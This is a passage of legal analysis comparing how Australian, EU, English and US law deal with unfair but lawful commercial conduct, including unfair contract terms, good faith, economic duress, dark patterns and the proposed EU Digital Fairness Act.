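A case about Medibank showed those limits. The health insurer had ended agreements with hospital pathology and radiology providers without telling all its members, who could find out when they were ill and received unexpected bills. In 2018 the Full Federal Court accepted that the conduct might have been harsh and unfair, but held that this did not make it unconscionable. In 2019 the ACCC recommended a separate ban on unfair trading practices, and consumer ministers took up the question in 2022.

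Much online selling causes a similar problem. The Australian Treasury's *Unfair trading tricks and traps to be banned* (2026) gives the example of a subscription that takes thirty seconds to start and half a day to cancel. A judge would hesitate to call this an offence against conscience, and the website may contain no false statements. Each customer loses little, but there may be a million customers. K&L Gates' *Unreasonable Manipulation, Unreasonable Distortion (Dark Patterns) To Be Banned* (2026) explains that the government meant its new ban to close gaps left by the rules on misleading conduct, unconscionable conduct and unfair contract terms, the last of which also carry penalties.

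Parliament passed the ban on 2 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to Bright Law's *Unfair trading practices ban passed by Parliament* (2026), a business must not, when supplying or offering goods or services, manipulate a consumer in a way that causes or is likely to cause detriment. An earlier draft covered only conduct that "unreasonably" manipulates, but the government dropped that word before introducing the bill. The Act also has specific rules on subscriptions and late-disclosed fees. Gupta's *Subscription traps and hidden fees will be banned in Australia* (2026) reports that the government consulted until 10 July on extending the protection to small businesses and franchisees.

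"Manipulates" is still a loaded word, and courts will have to decide how manipulation differs from ordinary advertising. But it at least directs them to how the seller affected the buyer's decision, which they can investigate without first deciding how disgraceful the seller's conduct was. The new ban doesn't seem to help the widow, though, because it protects people to whom a business supplies something, and she is selling.

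## Good faith in contract: the EU unfair-terms test and England's refusal of a general duty

The widow knew that she was selling her house for €120,000. People who open a bank account or join a gym usually know the price too, but they rarely read the other terms, and the business would not change them if asked. *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993), the EU's law on unfair terms in consumer contracts, requires courts to judge such terms by a standard of good faith. England applies the same standard to consumer contracts but refuses to impose a general duty of good faith on everyone who makes a contract.

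### Terms that nobody negotiated

Article 3 of the directive covers only terms that the business and the consumer did not negotiate individually. Such a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the two sides' rights and duties, to the consumer's disadvantage. A consumer is a person acting outside his trade or profession, so the directive does not protect a bakery that signs a bad lease for its oven.

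A term is not individually negotiated if the business drafted it in advance and the consumer therefore could not influence its substance. If a gym claims that a member negotiated one of its standard terms, the gym has to prove it. Negotiating one clause of a printed contract does not exempt the rest from review.

The preamble to *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* describes good faith as an overall evaluation of the interests involved. The evaluation gives particular weight to the parties' bargaining strength, whether the consumer had some inducement to agree, and whether the business supplied something to the consumer's special order. A business meets the requirement if it deals fairly and equitably with the consumer and takes his legitimate interests into account. Honesty alone is not enough, since a gym owner can sincerely believe that his cancellation terms are reasonable and be wrong.

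An annex lists seventeen kinds of terms that may be unfair. One kind makes a consumer who breaks the contract pay a disproportionately high sum. Another automatically extends a fixed-term contract unless the consumer objects by an unreasonably early date. The list is only indicative, so a court can uphold a term that appears on it and strike down one that does not. Still, it gives readers, and the language models that researchers have tested on unfair terms, specific kinds of terms to look for.

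Under Article 4, if the wording is plain and intelligible, a court may not review for unfairness the definition of the contract's main subject matter, or whether the price is adequate for what the consumer gets. Suppose a gym's contract plainly states that members pay €200 a month to use one treadmill in a cellar. A member can't use the directive to challenge the price, but he can challenge a clause that renews his membership for a year unless he cancels six months ahead.

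The exclusion also means that the directive would not help the widow, who complains only about the price. The directive sets a minimum standard across the EU, so member states may give consumers more protection, and it expressly allows for national laws that review prices or individually negotiated terms.

### Mr Aziz's default interest

Mohamed Aziz, a Moroccan who had worked in Spain since 1993, borrowed €138,000 from a savings bank in July 2007. He mortgaged the family home, which he already owned, and agreed to repay the loan in monthly instalments over 33 years. He stopped paying in June 2008, and the bank started enforcement proceedings. Nobody bid for the house at auction, a court approved its transfer at half its value, and Aziz lost his home in January 2011.

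Shortly before that, he had asked a court in Barcelona to annul one of the loan's terms as unfair. The Barcelona court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) how to apply the directive to several of the terms, including one that charged *default interest* of 18.75 per cent a year on any overdue sum. In its answer, *Mohamed Aziz v Caixa d'Estalvis de Catalunya, Tarragona i Manresa (Catalunyacaixa)* (2013), the CJEU turned the two vague phrases in article 3 into two questions.

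To decide whether a term causes a significant imbalance, a judge asks how much worse off it leaves the consumer than the national rules that would apply if the contract said nothing on the point. For default interest, the judge compares the agreed rate with the statutory one, and must also ask whether the agreed rate suits its purpose and goes no further than necessary.

Suppose, for illustration, that the statutory rate was 5 per cent. Interest on the €139,674 that the bank claimed as principal would then be about €7,000 a year, compared with about €26,200 at the clause's rate of 18.75 per cent. Aziz would owe about €19,200 a year more than if the contract had set no rate, which looks like a significant imbalance.

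To decide whether the imbalance is contrary to good faith, the judge imagines that the two sides had bargained over the term individually, and asks whether a business that treats its customers fairly could reasonably have expected the consumer to accept it. A borrower with a competent adviser would probably accept some surcharge, because late payment costs a lender money. But a fair lender could hardly assume he would accept nearly four times the statutory rate on the entire loan after missing a few instalments. On these figures the clause fails, but the CJEU left the decision to the Barcelona court.

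The result of the imagined negotiation can be uncertain. A borrower who is sure he will always pay on time might accept a harsh default rate in return for lower ordinary interest, and a lender might reasonably expect him to. A judge must therefore know what else was on offer, and article 4 requires him to consider the other terms and the circumstances in which the parties made the contract.

Even so, these questions are much easier to answer than whether something offends the decency of all fair and just thinkers. The comparison with national law relies mostly on rules that a legislature or earlier courts have already laid down, and the imagined negotiation concerns one kind of customer and one term. But because national rules differ, the same clause could be unfair in Spain and acceptable in a country with a higher statutory rate. The comparison also helps less with a new kind of service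 that national law has no rules for yet.

A term can fail the test even if it breaks no other law. Agence Europe's *Clause may be unfair even if it complies with national law* (2015) reports a later CJEU ruling, on default interest charged by two other Spanish banks, that a national court may find a clause unfair even if it meets the criteria in national legislation. So the directive covers part of the lawful-harm gap, though it exempts terms that merely repeat mandatory rules of national law.

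Spanish law did not let Aziz object to unfair terms in the enforcement proceedings, and the court that could hear his objection had no power to stop the eviction. The CJEU held that this made the directive's protection incomplete, because compensation would not give a family back its home. It also repeated that national judges who have the necessary facts must check consumer contracts for unfair terms even if nobody asks them to.

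### Courts that may strike out but not repair

Under article 6, an unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract does if it can exist without that term. If a default interest rate of 18.75 per cent is unfair, a court may not replace it with a reasonable one, because businesses could then try unfair terms without risk. The same reasoning applies to the German motorcycle dealer's price.

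This rule has had large consequences for foreign-currency loans. In the 2000s, hundreds of thousands of Poles took out mortgages linked to the Swiss franc because the interest was lower. The franc then rose sharply against the zloty, and their instalments rose with it.

One of these borrowers, Arkadiusz Szcześniak, had taken out a loan of about 330,000 zlotys (some €73,000) with his wife in 2008. The bank converted their instalments using the franc exchange rate in its own table. Polish courts treated such conversion clauses as unlawful, and most had come to hold that without them the whole loan contract was void, so each side had to return what it had received. Polish banks also wanted payment for the years in which borrowers had used the banks' money, often half the loan amount or more.

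In *Bank M. (Consequences de l'annulation du contrat)* (2023), the CJEU ruled that when a loan contract is annulled, the bank may recover only the capital it lent, plus default interest if the borrower repays it late. If banks could recover more, borrowers might be better off keeping to an unfair contract than challenging it. The court rejected the bank's objection that its customers would get their loans free of charge, because nobody may profit from their own wrongdoing. It also held that the stability of the financial markets was irrelevant to a directive that protects consumers. Borrowers may claim more than the return of their instalments if national law allows it and the result is proportionate.

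Suppose a couple borrowed 300,000 zlotys in 2008 and had paid 340,000 by 2023, but still owed much of the debt because the franc had risen. If a court annuls the loan, the bank returns 340,000 zlotys and the couple return 300,000. They keep the flat, receive a net 40,000 zlotys and owe nothing more, having had the loan for fifteen years without interest.

According to Notes from Poland (2023), analysts thought the ruling could cost Polish banks as much as 100 billion zlotys, then about €22 billion. *Commentary on the Decision of the Court of Justice* (2023) criticises the judgment for failing to combine deterrence with proportionate compensation. The criticism seems right about the amounts, because a bank whose exchange-rate table cost a borrower 2 per cent on each conversion loses the same decades of interest as one whose table cost him 10 per cent. But if the court had let banks charge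 the market price for the capital, they would have lost almost nothing by using the unfair clause, and the directive gives judges little basis for a result in between.

Hungarian courts looked for something in between. In 2007, two consumers leased a car under a contract in Swiss francs that put all the exchange-rate risk on them. They fell behind on their payments, and in 2013 the lender ended the lease and claimed about 1.64 million forints, more than half of it due to the exchange rate. The lower courts declared the contract valid but deducted what the consumers had lost because it was in francs (*Consolidating Bank M*, 2025).

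On 30 April 2025 the CJEU rejected this solution. The exchange-rate term defined the main subject matter of the lease, so the contract could hardly exist without it, and a court that changed the currency would be rewriting the term. The consumers were entitled to get back at least all their instalments and fees, while the lender could recover the car or its value. A court may fill the gap with a provision of national law if annulment would hurt the consumer, for instance by making a whole mortgage payable at once, but these consumers wanted the lease annulled. The Curia of Hungary then ruled in *The operative part of uniformity decision no. 10/2025 JPE* (2025) that Hungarian courts could no longer declare such contracts valid.

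The CJEU has also held that annulling a contract is not a penalty, so lenders can't invoke the rule that penalties must be proportionate. A bank that has lost fifteen years' interest may still see annulment as a penalty.

Several rulings in 2026 made it easier for banks to recover at least their capital. In Principle's *Bank can demand setoff even if it regards the contract as valid* (2026) reports a January ruling that a bank may set its own claim against the borrower's while still defending the contract. Other disputes concerned time limits, because a borrower whose bank claimed too late might keep both the instalments and the capital. *Limitation periods and restitution after loan invalidity* (2026) describes three judgments of 16 April. National law may restart the limitation period if the borrower acknowledges in court that he must repay the capital. A bank may sue for the capital before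 the borrower's own case has ended, provided that this doesn't seriously hinder him. In exceptional cases, a court may excuse a late claim on grounds of equity, using objective criteria such as the length of the proceedings and both sides' conduct.

WBJ's *Banks hail Swiss ruling* quotes the president of the Polish Bank Association welcoming these judgments as "the end of the dream of free apartments". Borrowers can still avoid paying interest, however. A bank's lawyer who read article 6 in 2008 would have learned that an unfair conversion clause would not bind the customer, but not that it could cost the bank all the interest on the loan.

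Besides freeing consumers from unfair terms, the directive requires states to provide ways of stopping businesses from using them, including lawsuits by consumer organisations. A 2019 amendment added penalties, which states may limit to terms that national law always treats as unfair, or to businesses that keep using a term after a final court decision against it. In a state that limits penalties this way, an AI agent drafting a contract could include a doubtful clause, tell its principal that a court might strike it out, and risk no fine before a final court decision against the clause. The agent's conduct towards customers, unlike its drafting, comes under a separate EU duty of professional diligence.

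### England's piecemeal solutions

English judges apply the directive's test under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which remained in force after the UK left the EU. The Act makes a term in a consumer contract unfair if it causes a significant imbalance contrary to good faith. It also covers negotiated terms, which the directive does not. Outside such special regimes, English law has no general duty of good faith.

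In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the owners of a business agreed to negotiate its sale with one prospective buyer and to stop dealing with anyone else, but then sold it to a rival bidder. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that an agreement to negotiate in good faith was too uncertain to enforce. It also thought such a duty inconsistent with a negotiator's freedom to pursue his own interests and to threaten to walk away in the hope of a better offer.

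Tom Bingham, later the senior Law Lord, had given a milder account in *Interfoto v Stiletto* (1989). A picture library had put an exorbitant charge for late returns in the small print of a delivery note, and the customer kept the pictures too long. The Court of Appeal refused to enforce the charge because the library had not fairly drawn the customer's attention to it. Bingham observed that many other legal systems would reach the same result through an overriding principle of good faith, while English law had developed piecemeal solutions to problems of unfairness.

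In Bingham's view, the difference is smaller than it looks. English courts can undo a contract because of a false statement, undue influence or an unconscionable bargain, and the widow's best hope in England would be the last of these. But a claimant must fit her case into one of the existing categories, and judges extend them cautiously.

The usual reasons for refusing a general duty of good faith are that it would create uncertainty and limit parties' freedom to pursue their own commercial interests within the contract. DLA Piper's *Good faith and relational contracts explored in Phones 4U v EE Limited* (2024) mentions both. These reasons reflect an ideal of self-reliance, under which businesses should protect themselves by asking questions, taking advice and writing down what they want.

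It is reasonable to expect self-reliance of two shipping companies with lawyers, but less so of a small shop that has to accept a large supplier's printed terms. Consumer legislation is already based on the view that self-reliance doesn't work for individuals. Certainty is a better argument against a general duty, but English courts already apply a good-faith standard to consumer contracts, which weakens the claim that good faith is unworkable.

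### Relational contracts

In *Yam Seng* (2013), the High Court judge George Leggatt held that courts could imply a duty of good faith into *relational contracts*. These require a high degree of communication and cooperation, depend on mutual trust, and involve unwritten expectations of loyalty. Examples might be a joint venture or a long distribution agreement, as opposed to a one-off sale of goods. Leggatt doubted that English law was ready to imply the duty into every commercial contract.

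Leggatt applied the idea again in 2018 to a joint venture in a hotel business. One partner had negotiated to sell his shares without telling the other, and had used his position to gain financially at the other's expense. According to Tanfield Chambers' *Good Faith; Bad Law?*, Leggatt found no breach of the stricter duties that trustees and company directors owe, but held that this "furtive and opportunistic" conduct breached a duty of good faith.

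The doctrine probably reached its high point in *Bates v Post Office* (2019). The claimants were subpostmasters, who ran local post offices under contract. The Post Office had demanded money from many of them to cover losses recorded by its faulty Horizon computer system. The High Court held that their contracts were relational and contained a duty of good faith. It listed nine characteristics of such contracts, including a long-term relationship, trust, and a substantial investment by one or both sides.

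Many claimants then tried to show that their own contracts had these characteristics. In *Candey v Bosheh* (2022), a law firm had agreed to be paid only if its client recovered money. The client settled for nothing, so the firm earned nothing. JD Supra reports that the Court of Appeal held that the client owed the firm no duty of good faith, because the contract could work without one and the duty was not so obvious that it went without saying. Peter Coulson, one of the judges, spoke of an avalanche of such claims, few of which had succeeded.

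Other Court of Appeal decisions take the same approach. In *Globe Motors v TRW*, which CMS quotes, the court said that no special rule applied to relational contracts and that everything depended on the language of the particular contract. JD Supra's *It's not you, it's me* describes a later case in which the court refused to interpret a contract less literally just because it was relational.

The latest detailed treatment is *Svella Connect v Virgin Media*, which the High Court decided on 26 August 2026. Svella, a contractor that installed fibre-optic cable, had settled a dispute with Virgin Media in return for a conditional promise of further work. Virgin Media's only customer for the network then cut its plans, leaving fewer than a third of the installations anticipated in the settlement. Svella argued, among other things, that Virgin Media had breached a duty of good faith.

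The judge, Edward Pepperall, dismissed this claim without a trial. *Another blow to the “relational contract”* (2026), a note from 4 Pump Court, the barristers' chambers that represented Virgin Media, explains that he asked whether the contract had a gap that a court had to fill, and treated the nine characteristics only as a check. Svella had not identified any gap. Solicitors Journal's *Svella Connect v Virgin Media* gives the same account. Pepperall also thought it inherently unlikely that a carefully negotiated settlement of a troubled relationship would contain an unwritten duty of good faith.

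English law now treats good faith much like any other term a court might add to a contract. The parties can write in a duty of good faith themselves. If they do, they must act honestly, avoid commercially unacceptable conduct and keep to the spirit of the contract as well as its wording, according to Bevan Brittan's summary of a 2022 Court of Appeal decision. Otherwise, a court will add the duty only where the contract needs it. *Beyond Relational Contracts* (2026) considers implying it in all commercial contracts, on the ground that good faith builds trust and helps businesses cooperate and adapt, but the courts are moving in the other direction.

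### The airline and the travel agent

The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel* is the clearest example of what English law leaves to morality. Times Travel was a small agency that sold almost only flights to and from Pakistan. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021), the airline (PIAC) was the only operator of those flights and could end the agency's contract at one month's notice. In 2011 and 2012 the two were in dispute over commission that the agency said PIAC owed it. PIAC offered a new contract if Times Travel gave up its claims. Otherwise the agency would lose its tickets, and with them nearly all of its business.

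Times Travel signed, and later asked the courts to undo the waiver for *economic duress*. According to the Law Gazette, this requires an illegitimate threat that caused the victim to sign and left it no reasonable alternative. PIAC had threatened only to end a contract by giving proper notice, which it had a right to do. The courts had to decide whether a threat to do something lawful can be illegitimate.

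The Supreme Court held that a threat to do something lawful can amount to duress, but that this threat did not. Lord Hodge, for the majority, traced *lawful-act duress* to the older rules of equity against "morally reprehensible behaviour". An example is a man who threatens to report a neighbour's son for theft unless the neighbour signs over his car. Scottish Legal News' *Travel agent loses Supreme Court appeal alleging lawful economic duress* reports that Hodge described PIAC's conduct as hard-nosed negotiation by a monopoly supplier, without the reprehensible means of pressure used in earlier cases. PIAC also genuinely believed that it did not owe the disputed commission.

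Nobody had found that PIAC acted in bad faith, but Hodge addressed that possibility in the UK Supreme Court's judgment. He concluded that Times Travel would have lost even if PIAC had known that it owed the money, because English law has no overriding doctrine of good faith in contracting and no doctrine of unequal bargaining power. The case did not depend on this point, so a later court could decide it differently.

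Lord Burrows agreed that PIAC should win, but only because of its genuine belief. On his test, as set out in the UK Supreme Court's official summary, a demand backed by a lawful threat is unjustified if the person making it deliberately created or increased the victim's vulnerability and does not genuinely believe he is owed what he claims. Loke and Sin (2022), in *Constructing Lawful Act Duress*, describe the disagreement as between judging all the circumstances together and asking specifically what makes the demand unjustified.

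The majority thought that Burrows's test would create uncertainty. Mondaq quotes Hodge's objection that a company often can't know its true legal position, because competent lawyers may disagree about it. That is true, but a company that is honestly unsure would pass Burrows's test, so the objection is mainly about the difficulty of proving what people believed. Burrows replied, with some justice, that the majority's own approach was uncertain. A businessman can more easily tell whether he really thinks the money is his than predict whether a judge will call his behaviour reprehensible.

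Australian law might well have treated PIAC differently if PIAC had known it owed the money. The *Ipstar* ruling suggests this, because it went against a supplier that resisted some claims it knew to be valid. On Hodge's view, an English monopolist that makes a small trader give up a debt they both know is due has only bargained hard. An AI agent built to follow English law could make that demand for its principal, provided it told no lies.

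## The EU ban on unfair commercial practices and the professional-diligence test

PIAC and Times Travel were both businesses, and European law holds a business to a much higher standard when it deals with a consumer. Directive 2005/29, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, prohibits traders from treating consumers unfairly before, during or after a sale. A law-following AI that sells to consumers would have to comply, even though the directive leaves the validity of contracts to contract law. Authorities can stop unfair practices and impose fines, and a 2019 amendment gave consumers individual remedies, such as damages.

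The directive covers only the promotion, sale and supply of products to consumers. The dealer who wants the widow's house is buying, so the directive mostly doesn't apply to him. The European Commission's guidance suggests it could apply to a buyer who also supplies a service, as a trader may do by valuing a consumer's gold before buying it. The nursing home that wants the widow's deposit by Friday is selling her a service, so the directive applies in full.

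### From the blacklist to the general clause

A court works from the specific to the general. It begins with Annex I, a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The list had 31 entries in 2005 and has grown since. One entry is falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time, to get an immediate decision. If the nursing home invented its Friday deadline to hurry the widow, it broke the law, and the court need not ask whether the deadline influenced her.

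If the practice is not on the list, the court applies the tests for misleading and aggressive practices. A practice is misleading if it either contains false information or deceives people with accurate information, and is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Leaving out or hiding information the consumer needs can also be misleading, as when a care home advertises its monthly fee but mentions the compulsory nursing charge only after the resident has moved in.

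A practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to change his decision. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, even without threatening force. Judges must consider, among other things, whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A manager who phones the widow every evening after the funeral to remind her that she is alone now is probably acting aggressively under this test, even if everything he tells her is true.

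The court needs the general clause in article 5 only if the practice is not unfair under these tests. Under the general clause, a practice is unfair if it is contrary to the requirements of *professional diligence* and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour.

The CJEU explained how the layers relate in *CHS Tour Services* (2013). Team4 Travel, an Austrian agency, sold skiing holidays to British school groups. Its brochure described certain hotels as exclusive to it on certain dates. The agency had contracts guaranteeing this and had checked with the hotels, but the hotels broke the contracts and also gave rooms to a competitor, CHS. When CHS sued, the lower Austrian courts sided with Team4 because it had been careful. The CJEU held that this care was irrelevant, because if a practice meets all the criteria for a misleading one, a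 court doesn't ask separately whether it was contrary to professional diligence.

In 2015 the CJEU went further and held that a single mistake affecting one customer can be a misleading practice, even if the company made it unintentionally and the customer could have found the correct information himself. A Hungarian cable company had told a subscriber the wrong end date for the period he had paid for, so he cancelled too late and was billed about €18. A company whose chatbot gives someone a wrong date could therefore break the ban even if nobody intended to mislead. An innocent mistake like this would not be enough for liability under section 826 of the German Civil Code.

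National parliaments cannot add to the blacklist, because the directive harmonises the law fully, with exceptions such as financial services. Belgium used to ban traders from making combined offers. In 2009 the CJEU considered the case of a petrol company that gave free breakdown cover to loyalty-card holders who bought 25 litres of fuel. It ruled that Belgium could not prohibit all combined offers in advance, since they were not on the blacklist. A court had to judge each offer by the directive's other tests.

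### Honest market practice and good faith

Article 2(h) defines professional diligence as the special skill and care that a trader may reasonably be expected to exercise towards consumers, judged by honest market practice, the general principle of good faith in the trader's field, or both.

The two measures of "skill and care", honest market practice and good faith, are both moral, although the phrase sounds like a technical standard. The word "honest" has the same function as "fair and just" in the German decency formula. If every ticket website displays a fake countdown, the practice is normal but not honest, so a judge can't decide the case just by finding out what traders usually do. Good faith requires the judge to consider the consumer's legitimate interests, as it does in the law on unfair terms.

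The question is narrower because it concerns the trader's own field. People expect more of a bank than of a flea-market stall, and most trades have customs, codes of conduct and statutes that a judge can consult. Heuking (2026), a German law firm, reports a February 2025 case about manipulative website designs used to sell ticket insurance. The Bamberg Higher Regional Court took the standard of professional diligence from article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, which prohibits manipulative interfaces. The moral standard thus becomes more definite as legislators write more related rules.

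The CJEU applied the general clause in a 2016 case about a Sony laptop sold with Windows preinstalled. The buyer refused to accept the software licence and wanted €450 back for the programs. Sony offered only to cancel the sale and refund the full €549. The court held that selling a computer only with its software is not unfair in itself. It considered whether Sony had informed the buyer properly, whether such bundles met the expectations of a large share of consumers, and whether the buyer could withdraw. These are sensible questions, but the second ties diligence to what customers are used to, which is awkward where a whole industry has led them to expect something worse.

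### Distorted choices and vulnerable groups

A practice that falls short of professional diligence is unfair only if it also appreciably impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and so causes a decision the consumer would not otherwise have taken. The decision can be a small one, such as whether to enter a shop. A shopkeeper who mutters insults as customers leave with their purchases behaves badly, but he has probably not distorted any of their decisions.

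To assess distortion, the judge considers the effect on the *average consumer*, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The CJEU adopted this description in 1998 in a case about German eggs sold as "six-grain" although the six cereals made up only 60 per cent of the hens' feed. According to the directive's preamble, the test is not statistical, and national judges must use their own judgement to decide how the average consumer would typically react. The average consumer is therefore partly an ideal, much like the decent people of the German formula, and a judge is not bound by a survey showing that 30 per cent of shoppers misunderstood a label.

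Two exceptions apply to people who need more protection. If a trader directs a practice at a particular group, such as teenagers, the judge considers the average member of that group. The judge does the same if a practice is likely to distort only the behaviour of a clearly identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this.

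Even then, the general clause protects a type of person. In *Amadio*, the Australian court could consider two particular people and what the bank manager had noticed about them. A European judge applying the general clause to the nursing home would instead ask how the average elderly customer reacts to its sales methods. Being unusually inexperienced for her age would help the widow little under this clause. She would do better to argue, under the test for aggressive practices, that the home knowingly exploited her bereavement.

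### Taste and decency

The directive leaves out a part of morality that good-morals clauses have often covered. Recital 7 excludes legal requirements of taste and decency, which vary widely between member states. A country may still ban street selling because its people find it objectionable, even where the practice doesn't limit anyone's freedom of choice, but it cannot base that ban on the directive. An advertisement for funeral plans that jokes about last week's plane crash is in terrible taste, but it is unlikely to make anyone buy a plan by mistake.

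German competition law changed in a similar way. A 1909 statute allowed injunctions and damages claims against anyone who acted contrary to good morals in the course of competition. In 2004 parliament replaced this clause with a ban on *unfair* acts that are likely to affect competition more than slightly, to the detriment of competitors, consumers or other market participants. The government explained that "good morals" seemed outdated because it needlessly branded a competitor as immoral.

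The old clause had recently led to a dispute over advertisements by the clothing company Benetton. The advertisements were photographs with the company's logo, including one of an oil-soaked seabird, one of children at work, and one of a bare buttock stamped "H.I.V. POSITIVE". In 1995 the BGH held that they offended good morals because they exploited pity for commercial gain. The publisher of the magazine that had printed them complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which set the decisions aside in 2000 because they violated press freedom. It held that the state has no legitimate interest in keeping citizens' minds free of the world's misery. The BGH then banned the HIV picture again, as a violation of human dignity, and the Constitutional Court set that decision aside in 2003.

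Under the newer tests, a judge has to identify whose decision or market position the conduct affected. This makes it harder to ban something merely because it is distasteful. It also limits the ban to a narrower part of the lawful-harm gap, unfair influence on consumers' choices.

### How rational is the average consumer?

People who are reasonably observant and circumspect still make predictable mistakes. They keep default settings, and they react differently to the same offer depending on how it is presented. If the law assumed that the average consumer never made such mistakes, traders could exploit them freely, because doing so would not count as distorting his behaviour. If it assumed that he made all of them, nearly every advertisement would be suspect.

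The CJEU considered this dispute in *Compass Banca* (C-646/22), decided on 14 November 2024. Between 2015 and 2018, an Italian bank offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance policies. Customers could take the loan alone, but the Italian competition authority thought that presenting the two together could make the policy look compulsory. The bank refused to leave seven days between the signing of the two contracts, and the authority fined it €4.7 million for an aggressive practice. An Italian court then asked the CJEU whether the average consumer was the perfectly rational buyer of economic theory or someone with limited rationality.

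The CJEU still defined the average consumer as reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, but held that cognitive biases may impair even that consumer's decisions. An authority must still establish that the particular practice could materially distort the average consumer's behaviour, so offering a loan and an insurance policy together is not automatically aggressive. Once an authority has found such a practice unfair, it may in principle order a pause between the two signatures, unless a measure less burdensome to the business would work equally well.

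This is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves regulators with a difficult evidence problem. An online seller may know from its own experiments that moving a button raises sales by 4 per cent. The regulator usually doesn't have those results, and even with them a judge couldn't obviously infer what the *average* consumer would have done. An AI agent that tests thousands of versions of a page could find effective manipulations that no human designer had thought of, but its test records would at least show how each version affected sales.

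### The Fitness Check

In 2022 the Commission began the Digital Fairness Fitness Check, a review of whether EU consumer law still worked online. It covered the directives on unfair commercial practices, unfair contract terms and consumer rights, the last of which deals mainly with information and withdrawal. Officials used a public consultation, surveys of consumers and businesses, earlier studies and inspections of websites, and published the results in October 2024.

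Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) lists *dark patterns* among the main problems the review found. These are interface designs that unfairly influence consumers, for instance through false claims of urgency. Consumer authorities checked 399 online shops and reported in January 2023 that 148 of them (37 per cent) used at least one of three such designs. Another problem was addictive design, which keeps people using a service or spending money, for example through gambling-like features in video games. About a third of the consumers surveyed said that features like autoplay had made them spend more time or money than they intended. The review also criticised personalised targeting that exploits people's vulnerabilities.

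The Fitness Check estimated the financial harm to consumers to be at least €7.9 billion a year. According to RPC's *European Commission consults on the Digital Fairness Act*, this figure excludes non-financial losses. Spread over about 450 million people, it is less than €18 each, which helps explain why few sue. The estimate is rough. To the extent that it depends on what consumers report, it misses people who never noticed the manipulation and may include some who only regretted a purchase.

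The Commission has since published higher figures. TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* puts the estimated cost of the practices at €10.3 billion a year and reports manipulative tactics on more than 80 per cent of popular shopping websites and apps. The difference from the earlier 37 per cent overstates any real increase, because the earlier inspection searched for only three designs. Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026) adds that new legislation could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year. That exceeds the estimated cost, so the two figures must measure different things.

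In its call for evidence for the review, the European Commission (2025) also wrote that the existing, largely principle-based rules do not give businesses or authorities enough legal certainty. Under the general clause, a regulator could in theory challenge almost any manipulative interface, but it may hesitate if it has to prove lack of diligence and material distortion each time.

Consumer groups and businesses drew different conclusions. The European consumer organisation BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) asked legislators to redefine the average consumer to reflect that anyone can be vulnerable online, and to make fairness by design part of professional diligence. This would have widened the general clause considerably. DigitalEurope's *DFA Industry Joint Letter March 2026* (2026) argued that better enforcement should come first, because companies that ignore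 the present rules will probably ignore new ones too. That argument is strong for fake countdowns, which are already illegal, but weaker for addictive design, where it is often unclear whether a company has broken any rule.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would repeal the 2005 directive and apply directly in every member state. It is not yet law, because the European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, according to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (4 December 2026). The rules would apply twelve months after the act enters into force, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). Lawyers writing in Legal 500's *Inside The EU’s Planned Digital Fairness Act* (2026) did not expect it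 to be in force before the end of 2028.

The proposal mainly adds specific bans and duties. Listing banned practices makes the law more predictable. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) counts 52 blacklisted practices, ten of them examples of dark patterns. They include false claims that a product is nearly sold out, pre-ticked boxes for extras, and buttons that shame people for declining an offer. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026), the Commission could update the blacklist by delegated act, so banning a new trick would not require another full round of legislation.

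A new chapter on "digital fairness" would impose further duties, and a breach of any of them would be an unfair practice in its own right. Ending a subscription, for instance, would have to be no more burdensome than starting it. Consumers would also be able to switch off features such as autoplay. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that several members of the European Parliament consider an off switch too weak, because addictive apps work by undermining the choice that users would have to make.

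Article 10, one of the new provisions, is fairly open-ended. It would prohibit any online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. It would work like a general clause limited to websites and apps, but without a separate professional-diligence test. Australia's new ban on manipulation takes a similar approach.

The general clause would stay much as it is, with the same definition of professional diligence and the same average consumer. According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), however, the vulnerability that a trader should foresee would include vulnerability due to personal circumstances. The 2005 text mentions only infirmity, age and credulity. If a nursing home marketed its rooms to recently widowed people, a judge could then ask how the average bereaved customer would react.

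The Commission could itself investigate the largest cross-border cases and impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) notes that courts and regulators could also require a business to produce evidence of how a practice was designed and how it affects consumers, and could hold a refusal against the business. This would address much of the difficulty *Compass Banca* leaves, because the seller usually has the test results.

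The proposal also has rules for AI agents that buy things on a consumer's behalf. The trader that provides such an agent would have to let the consumer choose whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none. If the provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if she had told it to buy without asking.

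## How the US Federal Trade Commission replaced a moral test with a cost-benefit test

American law also bans unfair treatment of consumers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is responsible for competition and consumer protection, enforces the ban. From 1964 to 1980, it openly asked whether a business had behaved immorally. It now has to compare the harm a practice does with its benefits.

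### Immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous

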